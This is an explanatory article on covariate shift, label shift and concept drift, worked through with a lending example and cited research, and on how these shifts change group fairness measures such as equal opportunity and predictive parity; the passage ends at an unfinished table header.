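# Covariate shift and the evaluation of fairness

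## What is covariate shift, and which fairness measures does it affect?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs, or covariates, while the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. For example, a bank that begins lending in a new region may get applicants with lower incomes or shorter credit histories than its old ones. This is covariate shift if a person with a given income and history is as likely to repay in one region as in the other.

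Covariate shift matters for fairness because auditors test models on a particular set of people. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model treats men and women alike takes a set of past applicants and compares how often the model approved each group and how often it was wrong about each. Whether those results also hold for next year's applicants, or for applicants in another region, depends on how they differ from the applicants in the set.

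### Inputs, labels and populations

Each person in such a problem has an input X, which is everything the model receives about them (such as income, debts and payment history), and a label Y, the true outcome. For a loan, Y = 1 if the person would repay and Y = 0 if not. Each person also belongs to a group A, such as a sex or an ethnic group, which may or may not be part of the input. Many models first produce a score R, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that Y = 1. A decision rule then turns the input or the score into a decision Ŷ. For example, a lender might approve everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Approval is the positive decision, Ŷ = 1.

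Here, a population is a joint distribution, which specifies how often each combination of input, group and label occurs. The evaluation population is the people on whom the model's fairness was measured, and the deployment population is the people on whom the lender uses the model. Machine learning researchers usually call these the "source" and the "target", and the source is often also the data on which the developers trained the model.

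Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the input distribution, the frequency of each kind of input. P(Y|X) is the conditional label probability, the chance of each label for a person with that input. If 40 per cent of applicants have a poor credit record, and 20 per cent of those with a poor record repay, then 8 per cent of all applicants have a poor record and repay.

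### The formal definition

Covariate shift is the case in which the first factor changes and the second does not:

P_eval(X) ≠ P_dep(X), while P_eval(Y|X) = P_dep(Y|X)

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but leaves P(Y|X) fixed. In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the inputs seen for each label do not, and in concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes. Amos Storkey gives a medical example of covariate shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Suppose a model predicts the risk of lung cancer in five years from a person's recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke. The mix of habits in the population changes, but the risk for a person with any given habit stays the same, assuming other people's smoking does not affect it.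 Storkey admits in a footnote that this ignores passive smoking and confounding factors, so the assumption leaves out a lot even in a textbook case.

Research on fairness adds the group to the formula. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, write the two populations, in effect, as

P_eval(x, a, y) = P_eval(x, a) × P(y|x, a)

P_dep(x, a, y) = P_dep(x, a) × P(y|x, a)

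The last factor has no subscript because it is the same in both. P(x, a) can change in any way, including the relative size of the groups and the inputs within each group. For example, one area may have fewer women among its loan applicants than another, while a woman with given characteristics is equally likely to repay in both. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) also states the condition group by group. Both versions require only that each group's repayment rate at each input stay the same when the population changes, so men and women with identical records may repay at different rates.

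Rezaei and colleagues mention economic trends and changes in who chooses to apply as causes of shifts in the applicant pool. Chen and colleagues add that people may alter their own features, or give up applying, in response to a lender's earlier decisions.

### Where the term comes from

The term "covariate shift" comes from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which deals with fitting a statistical model when the observed cases have a different input distribution from the whole population, as in sample surveys and designed experiments. Shimodaira showed that if the form of the model is wrong and the sample is large, it is best to weight each observation by how common its input is in the population divided by how common it is among the observations. If the form of the model is right, unweighted fitting is best.

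A later chapter by Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira, in the same 2009 collection, illustrates the reason with an example. A researcher fits a straight line to data that follow the curve y = −x + x³, plus some noise. The researcher has one hundred observations with x scattered widely around 0.5, but future inputs will be scattered more tightly around 0. The line that best fits the future data is very different, although the curve is the same. Weighting the old observations yields nearly the line that the future data would have given. A straight line summarises the curve over the region where the data lie, and an error rate is likewise a summary over that region.

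Shimodaira invented the term "covariate shift" for the paper's title, and said so when the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari asked about the name at a workshop in Tokyo. Recalling the exchange in the 2009 collection, Shimodaira called the attempt to indicate the context a failure, and noted that statisticians had long studied the broader problem as incomplete data or selection bias.

### Group fairness measures

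A group fairness measure is a statistic that an auditor computes separately for each group and then compares. Its ingredients are a few rates. The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of group a whose true label is positive. The selection rate is the share that receives a positive decision. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are the shares of truly positive and truly negative people who receive a positive decision, and the positive predictive value is the share of positive decisions that are correct. The usual criteria, for two groups labelled 0 and 1, are these:

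- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group.
- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The same holds for people who would repay and, separately, for people who would default.
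- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). Approved borrowers repay at the same rate in each group.
- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and each group a. Among members of a group with a score of 0.7, seven in ten repay.

The fairness gap is the difference between the groups in the rate that the criterion equalises, so the criterion holds when the gap is zero. Some auditors prefer a ratio. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists the "80% rule", which requires one group's selection rate to be at least 0.8 of the other's.

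The criteria rest on different ideas of what makes a decision unfair to a group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they found demographic parity inadequate. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving applicants who are likely to repay in one group and applicants who are unlikely to repay in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor when the groups' base rates differ. Predictive parity requires decisions to be equally reliable for every group, which matters to the person who has to act on them. According to *FairBED* (2026), a paper on designing experiments with fairness in mind, people in healthcare increasingly prioritise predictive parity.

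These criteria can conflict, and the best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true together, because one identity ties the rates to the base rate p:

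false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

where PPV is the positive predictive value. In the data from Broward County the base rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With unequal p and equal PPV, the two groups cannot also have equal true and false positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and people who turn out negative do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

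Hardt and colleagues call criteria like theirs "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, label and group, so an auditor can check them without seeing the inputs. But the selection rate, both error rates and the positive predictive value are averages over the inputs of a group's members, so covariate shift can change any of them, and with them the gap in demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds or predictive parity. If the score equals the true conditional label probability, however, it stays calibrated within groups as long as that probability does not change.

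### A lender with three kinds of applicant

For example, a lender sorts applicants from two groups, A and B, by credit record into low, middle and high. In both groups, applicants repay with probability 0.2 if their record is low, 0.5 if it is middle and 0.8 if it is high. The lender uses this probability as its score, which is the best possible predictor from the record alone. It approves applicants with middle and high records and refuses those with low ones.

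In the evaluation population each group has the same mix of records. For every 1,000 applicants in a group, the numbers are:

| Record | Share | Probability of repaying | Decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.2 | Refuse | 80 | 320 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.5 | Approve | 100 | 100 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.8 | Approve | 320 | 80 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.5 | | 500 | 500 |

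The lender approves 600 of the 1,000, a selection rate of 0.60. Of the 500 people who would repay, 420 get a loan, so the true positive rate is 0.84. Of the 500 who would default, 180 get one, a false positive rate of 0.36. The positive predictive value is 420 out of 600, or 0.70. These figures satisfy Chouldechova's identity, since with a base rate of 0.5 the first factor is 1, and 0.30/0.70 × 0.84 = 0.36, the false positive rate.

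Because the numbers are the same for groups A and B, the auditor finds no gap on any measure. The score is calibrated in both groups and also meets the conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues add. In each group, the average score is 0.644 among people who would repay and 0.356 among people who would default. Since the lender's predictions are imperfect, Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that all these conditions can hold together only because the base rates are equal. The figures are exact population values, so they contain no sampling error.

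### Conditions that usually come with the assumption

Researchers who assume covariate shift generally also assume, among other things, that the features are the same and are measured in the same way. Storkey calls changes in measurement "domain shift" and gives the example of a camera company that wants to sell its pattern recognition software for use on other cameras. The lender would have this problem if a second credit bureau graded records more generously, so that "middle" included people the first bureau would have called low.

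The label must also be defined the same way in both populations. If one branch counts a loan as in default after one missed payment and another only after three, P(Y|X) differs between them even when their borrowers behave identically.

Overlap must also hold, meaning that every input that occurs in deployment also occurs in the evaluation population. Rezaei and colleagues write this as P_trg(x, a) > 0 ⇒ P_src(x, a) > 0. The formula includes the group a, so the input must occur among evaluated members of the same group. An applicant with no credit history would violate overlap, because the evaluation data contain no such applicants.

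Shai Ben-David, another contributor to the 2009 collection, argues that without overlap, the assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same has almost no content. Suppose each number between 0 and 1 is labeled 1 if the hundredth digit of its decimal expansion is 1, and 0 otherwise. A model is trained only on numbers labeled 1 and deployed only on numbers labeled 0. P(Y|X) is the same throughout, and no threshold rule can tell the two sets of numbers apart, yet a model that always predicts 1 is always right in training and always wrong in deployment. Ben-David considers it unlikely that the same point will appear in both samples when the range of possible inputs is large, as it is for people described by dozens of features. He therefore wants some restriction on how labels may depend on inputs, such as a roughly linear relation.

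The three-level example is built to avoid these difficulties. Suppose the lender applies the same model and rule to a second set of applicants. Their records are again low, middle or high, and in both groups, applicants with a given record are as likely to repay as before. Only the share of applicants with each record has changed, possibly more in one group than in the other. Would an auditor still find no gap?

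## How does covariate shift differ from label shift and concept drift?

Suppose 50 per cent of a lender's old applicants would have repaid, but only 38 per cent of its new applicants would. The drop could be covariate shift, where more of the new applicants have poor credit records but people with any given record are as likely to repay as before. It could be label shift, where more of the new applicants are in financial trouble but people in trouble have the same kinds of records as before. Or it could be concept drift, where, for example, a recession has made people with the same record less likely to repay.

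### Two ways to split a joint distribution

The definition of covariate shift starts from the split P(X) × P(Y|X). The same joint distribution also splits the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(Y) is the frequency of each label, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among people with a given label. In the lender's evaluation population, 64 per cent of the people who would repay have a high record, 20 per cent have a middle one and 16 per cent have a low one. Among would-be defaulters, 16 per cent have a high record, 20 per cent have a middle one and 64 per cent have a low one.

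*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of the distributions P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) change. In these terms, covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, and concept drift changes P(Y|X). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three categories.

When one split has a fixed factor, both factors of the other split usually move. Under covariate shift the new base rate is

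P_dep(Y = 1) = Σ P_dep(x) × P(Y = 1|x), summed over the inputs x

Under covariate shift, the base rate P(Y) is an average of the unchanged probabilities P(Y|X) with new weights, so it usually changes. It can stay the same by coincidence. If 30 per cent of the lender's applicants had low records, 40 per cent middle and 30 per cent high, the base rate would still be 0.50. But P(X|Y) would then have to change, as González and colleagues point out, because P(X) is determined by P(Y) and P(X|Y) and could not change if both stayed the same.

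Label shift affects P(Y|X) in a very regular way. Write the odds of repayment at an input x as P(Y = 1|x) / P(Y = 0|x). By Bayes' rule these equal the odds in the whole population, P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0), times the ratio P(x|Y = 1) / P(x|Y = 0). Label shift leaves that last ratio alone, so

new odds at x = old odds at x × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

The odds at every input are multiplied by the same factor. This changes the odds except where the label was already certain, because odds of zero or infinity stay the same when multiplied.

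Covariate shift and label shift can be the same event if each input has only one possible label, a case mentioned in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). González and colleagues give an example in which positive cases always fall in one range of numbers and negative cases in another. If positive cases become more common, P(X) and P(Y) both change while P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) stay the same. To keep the terms distinct, González and colleagues require P(X|Y) to change under covariate shift.

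Label shift and concept drift overlap more often, because label shift nearly always changes P(Y|X). Taken literally, "concept drift" would include label shift. González and colleagues avoid this by using "concept shift", their name for concept drift, only when P(X|Y) also changes, so that a new base rate alone cannot explain the change in P(Y|X).

### Three ways for repayment to fall

In the lender's example, the base rate of one group of applicants could fall from 0.50 to 0.38 through covariate shift, label shift or concept drift. Cells with three figures give them for low, middle and high records, in that order.

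| | Evaluation | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.46, 0.20, 0.34 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| Probability of repaying | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.13, 0.38, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.38, 0.68 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Records of people who would repay | 0.16, 0.20, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.53, 0.21 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.64 | 0.08, 0.20, 0.72 |
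| Records of people who would default | 0.64, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.65, 0.32, 0.03 | 0.64, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.59, 0.20, 0.21 |

Under covariate shift, the lender's score is still right for each applicant. An applicant with a middle record still has an even chance of repaying, but fewer applicants have good records. Under label shift, the people who would repay have the same mix of records as before, and so do the people who would default, but more applicants would default. The overall odds of repayment fall from 1 to 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61, so the odds at each record are multiplied by 0.61. For a low record, they fall from 0.25 to 0.15, which is a probability of 0.13. Under concept drift, the mix of records stays the same, but an applicant with any given record is 12 percentage points less likely to repay.

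Label shift and concept drift give the same figure for middle records, 0.38, and nearly the same for high ones. A lender that looked only at repayment by its approved borrowers, who all have middle or high records, would struggle to tell label shift from concept drift.

The distinction matters as soon as the lender tries to work out anything about the new applicants before they have had time to repay. Suppose it wants to know their base rate and has only their records. If it assumes covariate shift, it can average its old scores over the new applicants. If it assumes label shift, it can reason that 84 per cent of people who would repay have a middle or high record, against 36 per cent of people who would default, and solve for the base rate p that fits the share of new applicants with such records:

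0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = share with a middle or high record

Either method is right if its assumption is right, and can be far off otherwise:

| What happened | Estimate if the lender assumes covariate shift | Estimate if it assumes label shift | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Label shift | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Concept drift | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Under concept drift both methods return the old base rate, because in this example the records have not changed at all.

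González and colleagues used Amazon product reviews to measure how much error one of these mistakes causes. They trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative ones and used several methods to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They produced label shift by varying the share of positive reviews and picking at random within each class. When the share in the sample was 0.5 higher than in training, averaging the classifier's scores missed the true share by 0.16 on average. An algorithm that assumes label shift, and adjusts the scores and the estimated share in turn until they agree, missed by 0.024. They knew of no method of this kind that could handle concept shift, and they argue that the model would have to learn from new labelled examples.

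It is not always obvious which kind of shift an event will cause. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example of concept shift. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses economic conditions that raise default rates in some groups more than others as an example of label shift within groups. If a recession pushes more people into the kind of trouble that has always led to default, would-be defaulters will have the same mix of records as before, which is label shift. If people with excellent records lose their jobs, the share of would-be defaulters with high records will rise, as it does from 0.16 to 0.21 in the concept drift column.

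### Causes and effects

According to one influential account, which conditional distribution stays fixed when the data distribution shifts depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect, P(effect|cause), is independent of how often each cause occurs. If the distribution of causes changes, there is therefore no particular reason to think that the mechanism has changed too.

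In causal prediction, the model predicts an effect from its causes. The mechanism is P(Y|X), so a change in the inputs should produce covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice a gene, meaning which pieces of the RNA copy it will cut out and which it will join together. The basic splicing machinery may be much the same in different species even though their genomes differ, so a splicing model trained on one species might also work on another. Storkey's example of smokers is also causal prediction, since smoking causes cancer.

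In anticausal prediction, the model predicts a cause from its effects. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits predicts which digit the writer meant, and that intention caused the image. The mechanism is P(X|Y), the way people draw each digit, and it should stay the same when some digits become more or less common, while P(Y|X) should change. González and colleagues give the example of a program trained on decimal digits and then used on binary numbers, where a stroke that might have been a 1 or a 7 is now certainly a 1.

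Diagnosis is also anticausal, because diseases cause symptoms. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes an outbreak in which the disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a person with those symptoms is more likely to have it. Suppose 80 per cent of infected people have a fever and 10 per cent of everyone else does. If 1 per cent of people are infected, someone with a fever has a 7 per cent chance of being infected; if 10 per cent are, the chance is 47 per cent. If a fairness audit of a diagnostic model assumed that P(Y|X) was stable, it would misestimate the risk of nearly every patient, even with perfect data on who has a fever.

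There is some indirect evidence for the causal account. If P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X) when the inputs are causes, extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model learn to predict effects from causes, but they may help it predict causes from effects. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against results from three other studies and found support for it. A later overview, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), concludes that covariate shift should hold only in the causal direction. However, the check concerns learning within a single population, so it doesn't directly test whether P(Y|X) stays the same when a model moves to another one. The argument also assumes that no unobserved factor influences both the cause and the effect.

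Many real problems involve predicting an outcome from both its causes and its effects. A doctor estimating the risk of lung cancer may know that a patient smokes, which is a cause, and that the patient coughs, which may be an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) analyses such problems. Covariate shift can hold if the new population differs only in its causes, for example because more people smoke. It fails if the effects also change directly, for example because patients in the new population are quicker to mention a cough, which makes a reported cough weaker evidence of cancer.

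Lending is hard to classify as covariate shift or label shift. Income and debts plausibly influence whether someone can repay, which favours covariate shift. But Asiaee and Aryan treat indicators of creditworthiness as stable given whether the person defaults, which fits the anticausal reading. A missed payment on another card could be seen either way, because it adds to the person's debts and may be a symptom of the trouble that will make them default on this loan. Causal reasoning gives an auditor a reason to expect one kind of shift, but I don't expect it to settle the question for a credit file with dozens of entries.

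How the data was collected can matter as much as the causal direction. Suppose a bank builds its evaluation set from current customers, after closing the accounts of people who defaulted. This selects people by an effect of the label, so at every record, the people in the data will look more likely to repay than applicants with that record are. If an auditor instead selects people using only their inputs, for example by taking more applicants with low records, P(Y|X) stays the same by construction, regardless of the causal direction.

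### Rival uses of the same words

Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found that papers on this subject use several names for one type of change and also use the same name for different types. González and colleagues list seven other names for label shift, which they call prior probability shift, including "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift".

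Usage differs most between people who compare two fixed populations and people who study data streams, in which cases arrive continuously. In the data-stream literature, concept drift often means any change in P(X, Y), so covariate shift is one kind of concept drift. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift, whether or not P(X) also changes. They call a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) alone "virtual" drift, which is the same as covariate shift. They also record older meanings of "virtual drift", including a change that appears only because the data represent reality incompletely, and a change in the data that moves the decision boundary. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "virtual drift" for any change in P(X) and notes that its categories can overlap, so virtual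 drift may occur together with real drift.

Gama and colleagues illustrate the types of drift with a person who reads property news while looking for a flat. Articles about homes are relevant to this reader, and articles about holiday houses are not. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the relevance of the two topics switches, which is real drift. If a crisis leads to more articles about homes and fewer about holiday houses, Gama and colleagues call it a change in the prior probabilities of the classes, which is label shift. It is also covariate shift if the topic alone determines whether an article is relevant, because the input then determines the label.

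Some definitions of label shift actually describe covariate shift or concept drift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. But P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs, so it can then change only if P(X) changes, which is covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in the labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same. In that case P(Y|X) must have changed, which is concept drift. Readers therefore have to check which distribution is held fixed when a paper uses the term "label shift".

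"Covariate shift" has a second meaning in work on how fairness carries over between hospitals. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) draw a causal graph of the group A, the inputs X and the label Y, and add a variable for the environment, such as the hospital. An arrow from the environment to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its other causes, changes between environments. An arrow to the inputs is a covariate shift, an arrow to the label is a label shift and an arrow to the group is a demographic shift. Several arrows make a compound shift. When a skin condition causes the image, a covariate shift in this sense is a change in P(X|Y, A), perhaps because the second clinic uses a different camera. That would usually change P(Y|X), which the standard definition holds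 fixed. Schrouff and colleagues use "exclusive covariate shift" for the case in which only P(X) changes.

Writers who keep to the standard definition also disagree about the camera example. González and colleagues give a damaged sensor, or new lighting around a camera, as an example of covariate shift in which the base rate stays the same. Storkey would call it domain shift. Storkey's term seems safer, because a blurred image may not support the same conclusion as an unblurred one that happens to look the same.

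### Does group membership count as an input?

For fairness, defining covariate shift also requires choosing whether to fix P(Y|X) or P(Y|X, A). Rezaei and colleagues fix P(Y|X, A). *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) does too, although its model does not receive the group as an input.

The two versions differ because the probability for everyone with input x is an average over the groups:

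P(Y = 1|x) = Σ P(a|x) × P(Y = 1|x, a), summed over the groups a

Suppose that middle-record applicants repay with probability 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, and that each group makes up half of these applicants. Their overall probability of repaying is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. The lender then moves to an area where the second group makes up 80 per cent of them. The probability of repaying given record and group has not changed, but the overall probability is now 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. A model that uses only the record will still give these applicants a score of 0.50, which is now too high on average. The score was always too low for the first group and too high for the second, but these errors cancelled out while the groups were of equal size.

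P(Y|X) can also stay the same while P(Y|X, A) changes. If each group still makes up half of the middle-record applicants, but both now repay with probability 0.5, the overall probability is 0.5 as before. An auditor who checked only P(Y|X) would miss that the chance of repaying has changed in both groups. Group fairness measures are averages within each group, so the auditor needs P(Y|X, A) to be stable.

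Leaving out the group is one case of a general problem. In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Tasche (2022) proved that covariate shift can disappear when a model receives less information about each person, whether because an input is removed or because categories are merged. Suppose a credit bureau starts reporting only whether a record is high. People without a high record repay with probability 0.30 in the evaluation population, but with probability 0.33 after the covariate shift in the lender's table, because more of them have middle records. By Tasche's theorem, the reduced inputs preserve covariate shift for every deployment population with overlap only if they predict the label exactly as well as the full inputs did. Otherwise, they may still preserve it for some populations, for example if the mix of groups at each record happens to stay the same.

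Label shift is more robust in this respect, because if the distribution of the full inputs is fixed for each label, so is the distribution of anything computed from them. In the lender's label shift column, among people who would repay, the share without a high record is 36 per cent both before and after the shift.

This holds when the group is one of the inputs whose distribution given the label stays fixed. Asiaee and Aryan study a different condition, in which P(X|Y, A) is fixed but each group's base rate can change by a different amount. Suppose a disease becomes more common among women only, and sick women and sick men tend to have different symptoms. Women then make up a larger share of sick people, so the symptoms of sick people as a whole change, and P(X|Y) changes even though P(X|Y, A) does not. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives two examples of this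 kind of shift, a new contraceptive pill that affects only women and new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. The pill is the more convincing example, because new criteria may change who is labelled ill, and the symptoms of the people with that label could then change too.

In demographic shift, the groups change in size but P(X, Y|A) stays the same, so the distribution of features and outcomes within each group does not change. Some papers use the broader term subpopulation shift, where the subgroups need not be demographic. Demographic shift satisfies Rezaei and colleagues' definition of covariate shift, which conditions on the group. It need not satisfy the version without the group, since growth in the second group can lower the overall repayment rate among people with middle records.

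Havaldar and colleagues use the term asymmetric covariate shift for the case in which the distribution of inputs changes for one group but not the other, while P(Y|X, A) stays fixed. They expect it where the training data cover one group well and another only in part. In their example, a model predicts clicks on advertisements. Small businesses spend less on advertising than large ones, so the training data contain fewer of their advertisements, and the model is likely to be used on small-business advertisements unlike those it was trained on.

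The same thing could happen to the lender if group A kept its old mix of records while group B's became 0.5 low, 0.4 middle and 0.1 high. If the groups stayed equal in size, group B would then make up two thirds of the middle-record applicants instead of half. The overall probability of repayment at each record would not change in this example, because both groups repay at the same rate when their records are the same. P(Y|X) and P(Y|X, A) therefore both stay fixed.

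## Why does a fairness measure change when only the inputs change?

A fairness measure compares averages over the people in each group, so it can change when only the inputs change. In the lender's second set of applicants, one group contains more people with poor records than before, so its averages change and gaps open between the groups.

### Four rates as averages over the inputs

Write q(x, a) for P(Y = 1|x, a), the probability that a member of group a with input x has the positive label. Write d(x, a) for the decision rule, which is 1 if the lender approves such a person and 0 if it refuses. Covariate shift changes neither of them. It changes only P(x|a), the share of group a that has input x. With every sum running over the inputs x, the rates for group a are:

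base rate = Σ P(x|a) × q(x, a)

selection rate = Σ P(x|a) × d(x, a)

true positive rate = Σ P(x|a) × q(x, a) × d(x, a) / Σ P(x|a) × q(x, a)

false positive rate = Σ P(x|a) × (1 − q(x, a)) × d(x, a) / Σ P(x|a) × (1 − q(x, a))

positive predictive value = Σ P(x|a) × q(x, a) × d(x, a) / Σ P(x|a) × d(x, a)

The decision depends only on the input and the group. So among people with the same input and group, those who would repay are as likely to get a loan as those who would default, and the share who would repay and get a loan is q × d. Chen and colleagues write the true positive rate as a ratio of this kind and observe that P(x|a) is the only part that can vary under covariate shift.

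The rates react differently to the same change because they average different things over different people. The selection rate averages the decision over the whole group, the true positive rate averages it over the people who would repay, and the false positive rate averages it over those who would default. The positive predictive value averages the chance of repaying over the people the lender approves.

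### One group's records get worse

Suppose group A keeps its old mix of records, with 40 per cent low, 20 per cent middle and 40 per cent high. Group B's mix becomes 50 per cent low, 40 per cent middle and 10 per cent high. For every 1,000 applicants in group B, the numbers are now:

| Record | Applicants | Decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | Refuse | 100 | 400 |
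| Middle | 400 | Approve | 200 | 200 |
| High | 100 | Approve | 80 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | | 380 | 620 |

The lender approves 500 of the 1,000 applicants, a selection rate of 0.50. Of the 380 who would repay, 280 get a loan, so the true positive rate is 0.74. Of the 620 who would default, 220 get a loan, so the false positive rate is 0.35. The positive predictive value is 280 out of 500, or 0.56. Group A's figures, in the same order, are still 0.60, 0.84, 0.36 and 0.70. The audit found no gap on any measure, but the groups now differ by 0.10 in both selection rate and true positive rate, and by 0.14 in positive predictive value.

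The false positive rate hardly moves because the number of approved defaulters in group B (up from 180 to 220) and the total number of defaulters in the group (up from 500 to 620) grow in nearly the same proportion. The true positive rate falls because 26 per cent of the people in group B who would repay now have low records, up from 16 per cent, and the lender refuses everyone with a low record. The positive predictive value falls because only a fifth of group B's approved borrowers now have high records, down from two thirds.

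An auditor who used the 80 per cent rule would see no problem, since group B's selection rate is 83 per cent of group A's. An auditor who compared true positive rates would find that good borrowers are less likely to get a loan if they are in group B. The two conditions on average scores that Kleinberg and colleagues studied also fail. Among people who would repay, the average score is now 0.48 in group B and 0.64 in group A. Among people who would default, it is 0.32 in group B and 0.36 in group A. Their theorem implies that at least one of these conditions had to fail, because the score is still calibrated and the base rates now differ, at 0.38 in group B and 0.50 in group A.

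### Which changes in the inputs matter

The ratio that Shimodaira used, an input's new share divided by its old one, is called its importance weight. For group B the weights are 1.25 for low records, 2 for middle ones and 0.25 for high ones. Multiplying each old share by its weight gives the new selection rate:

0.4 × 1.25 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.50

The weights average 1 over the evaluation population, so the selection rate changes only if the approved inputs have a higher or lower average weight than the refused ones. If applicants only move between middle and high records, the lender approves them either way and the selection rate stays at 0.60. Each of the other rates has its own blind spot of this kind, as some further changes in group B's records show:

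| Low, middle, high | Base rate | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 (evaluation) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

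If group B's shares of low, middle and high records are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, demographic parity between the groups still holds and the other criteria fail. With shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, predictive parity still holds because group B's approved borrowers still include one middle record for every two high ones, but the group's selection rate halves. With shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the base rate stays at 0.50 and the other four rates change. An auditor who checked only the base rates would therefore miss the rise in the false positive rate from 0.36 to 0.52.

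A shift is less likely to preserve equalised odds by chance. With three kinds of record, the shares must give the old true positive rate, give the old false positive rate and add up to 1. That makes three equations for three unknown shares, and the only solution is the old mix. With more kinds of record, other mixes would also work, but there would be no particular reason to expect one of them.

The same arithmetic applies to two groups within one population. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) sorts differences between subgroups into covariate shift, label shift and other kinds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that gaps in error rates reflect the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

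### The same fall in repayment from three causes

Covariate shift lowered group B's base rate from 0.50 to 0.38. Label shift or concept drift could have lowered it just as far, and the distributions given earlier for those two cases lead to quite different fairness results:

| | Group A, unchanged | Group B, covariate shift | Group B, label shift | Group B, concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
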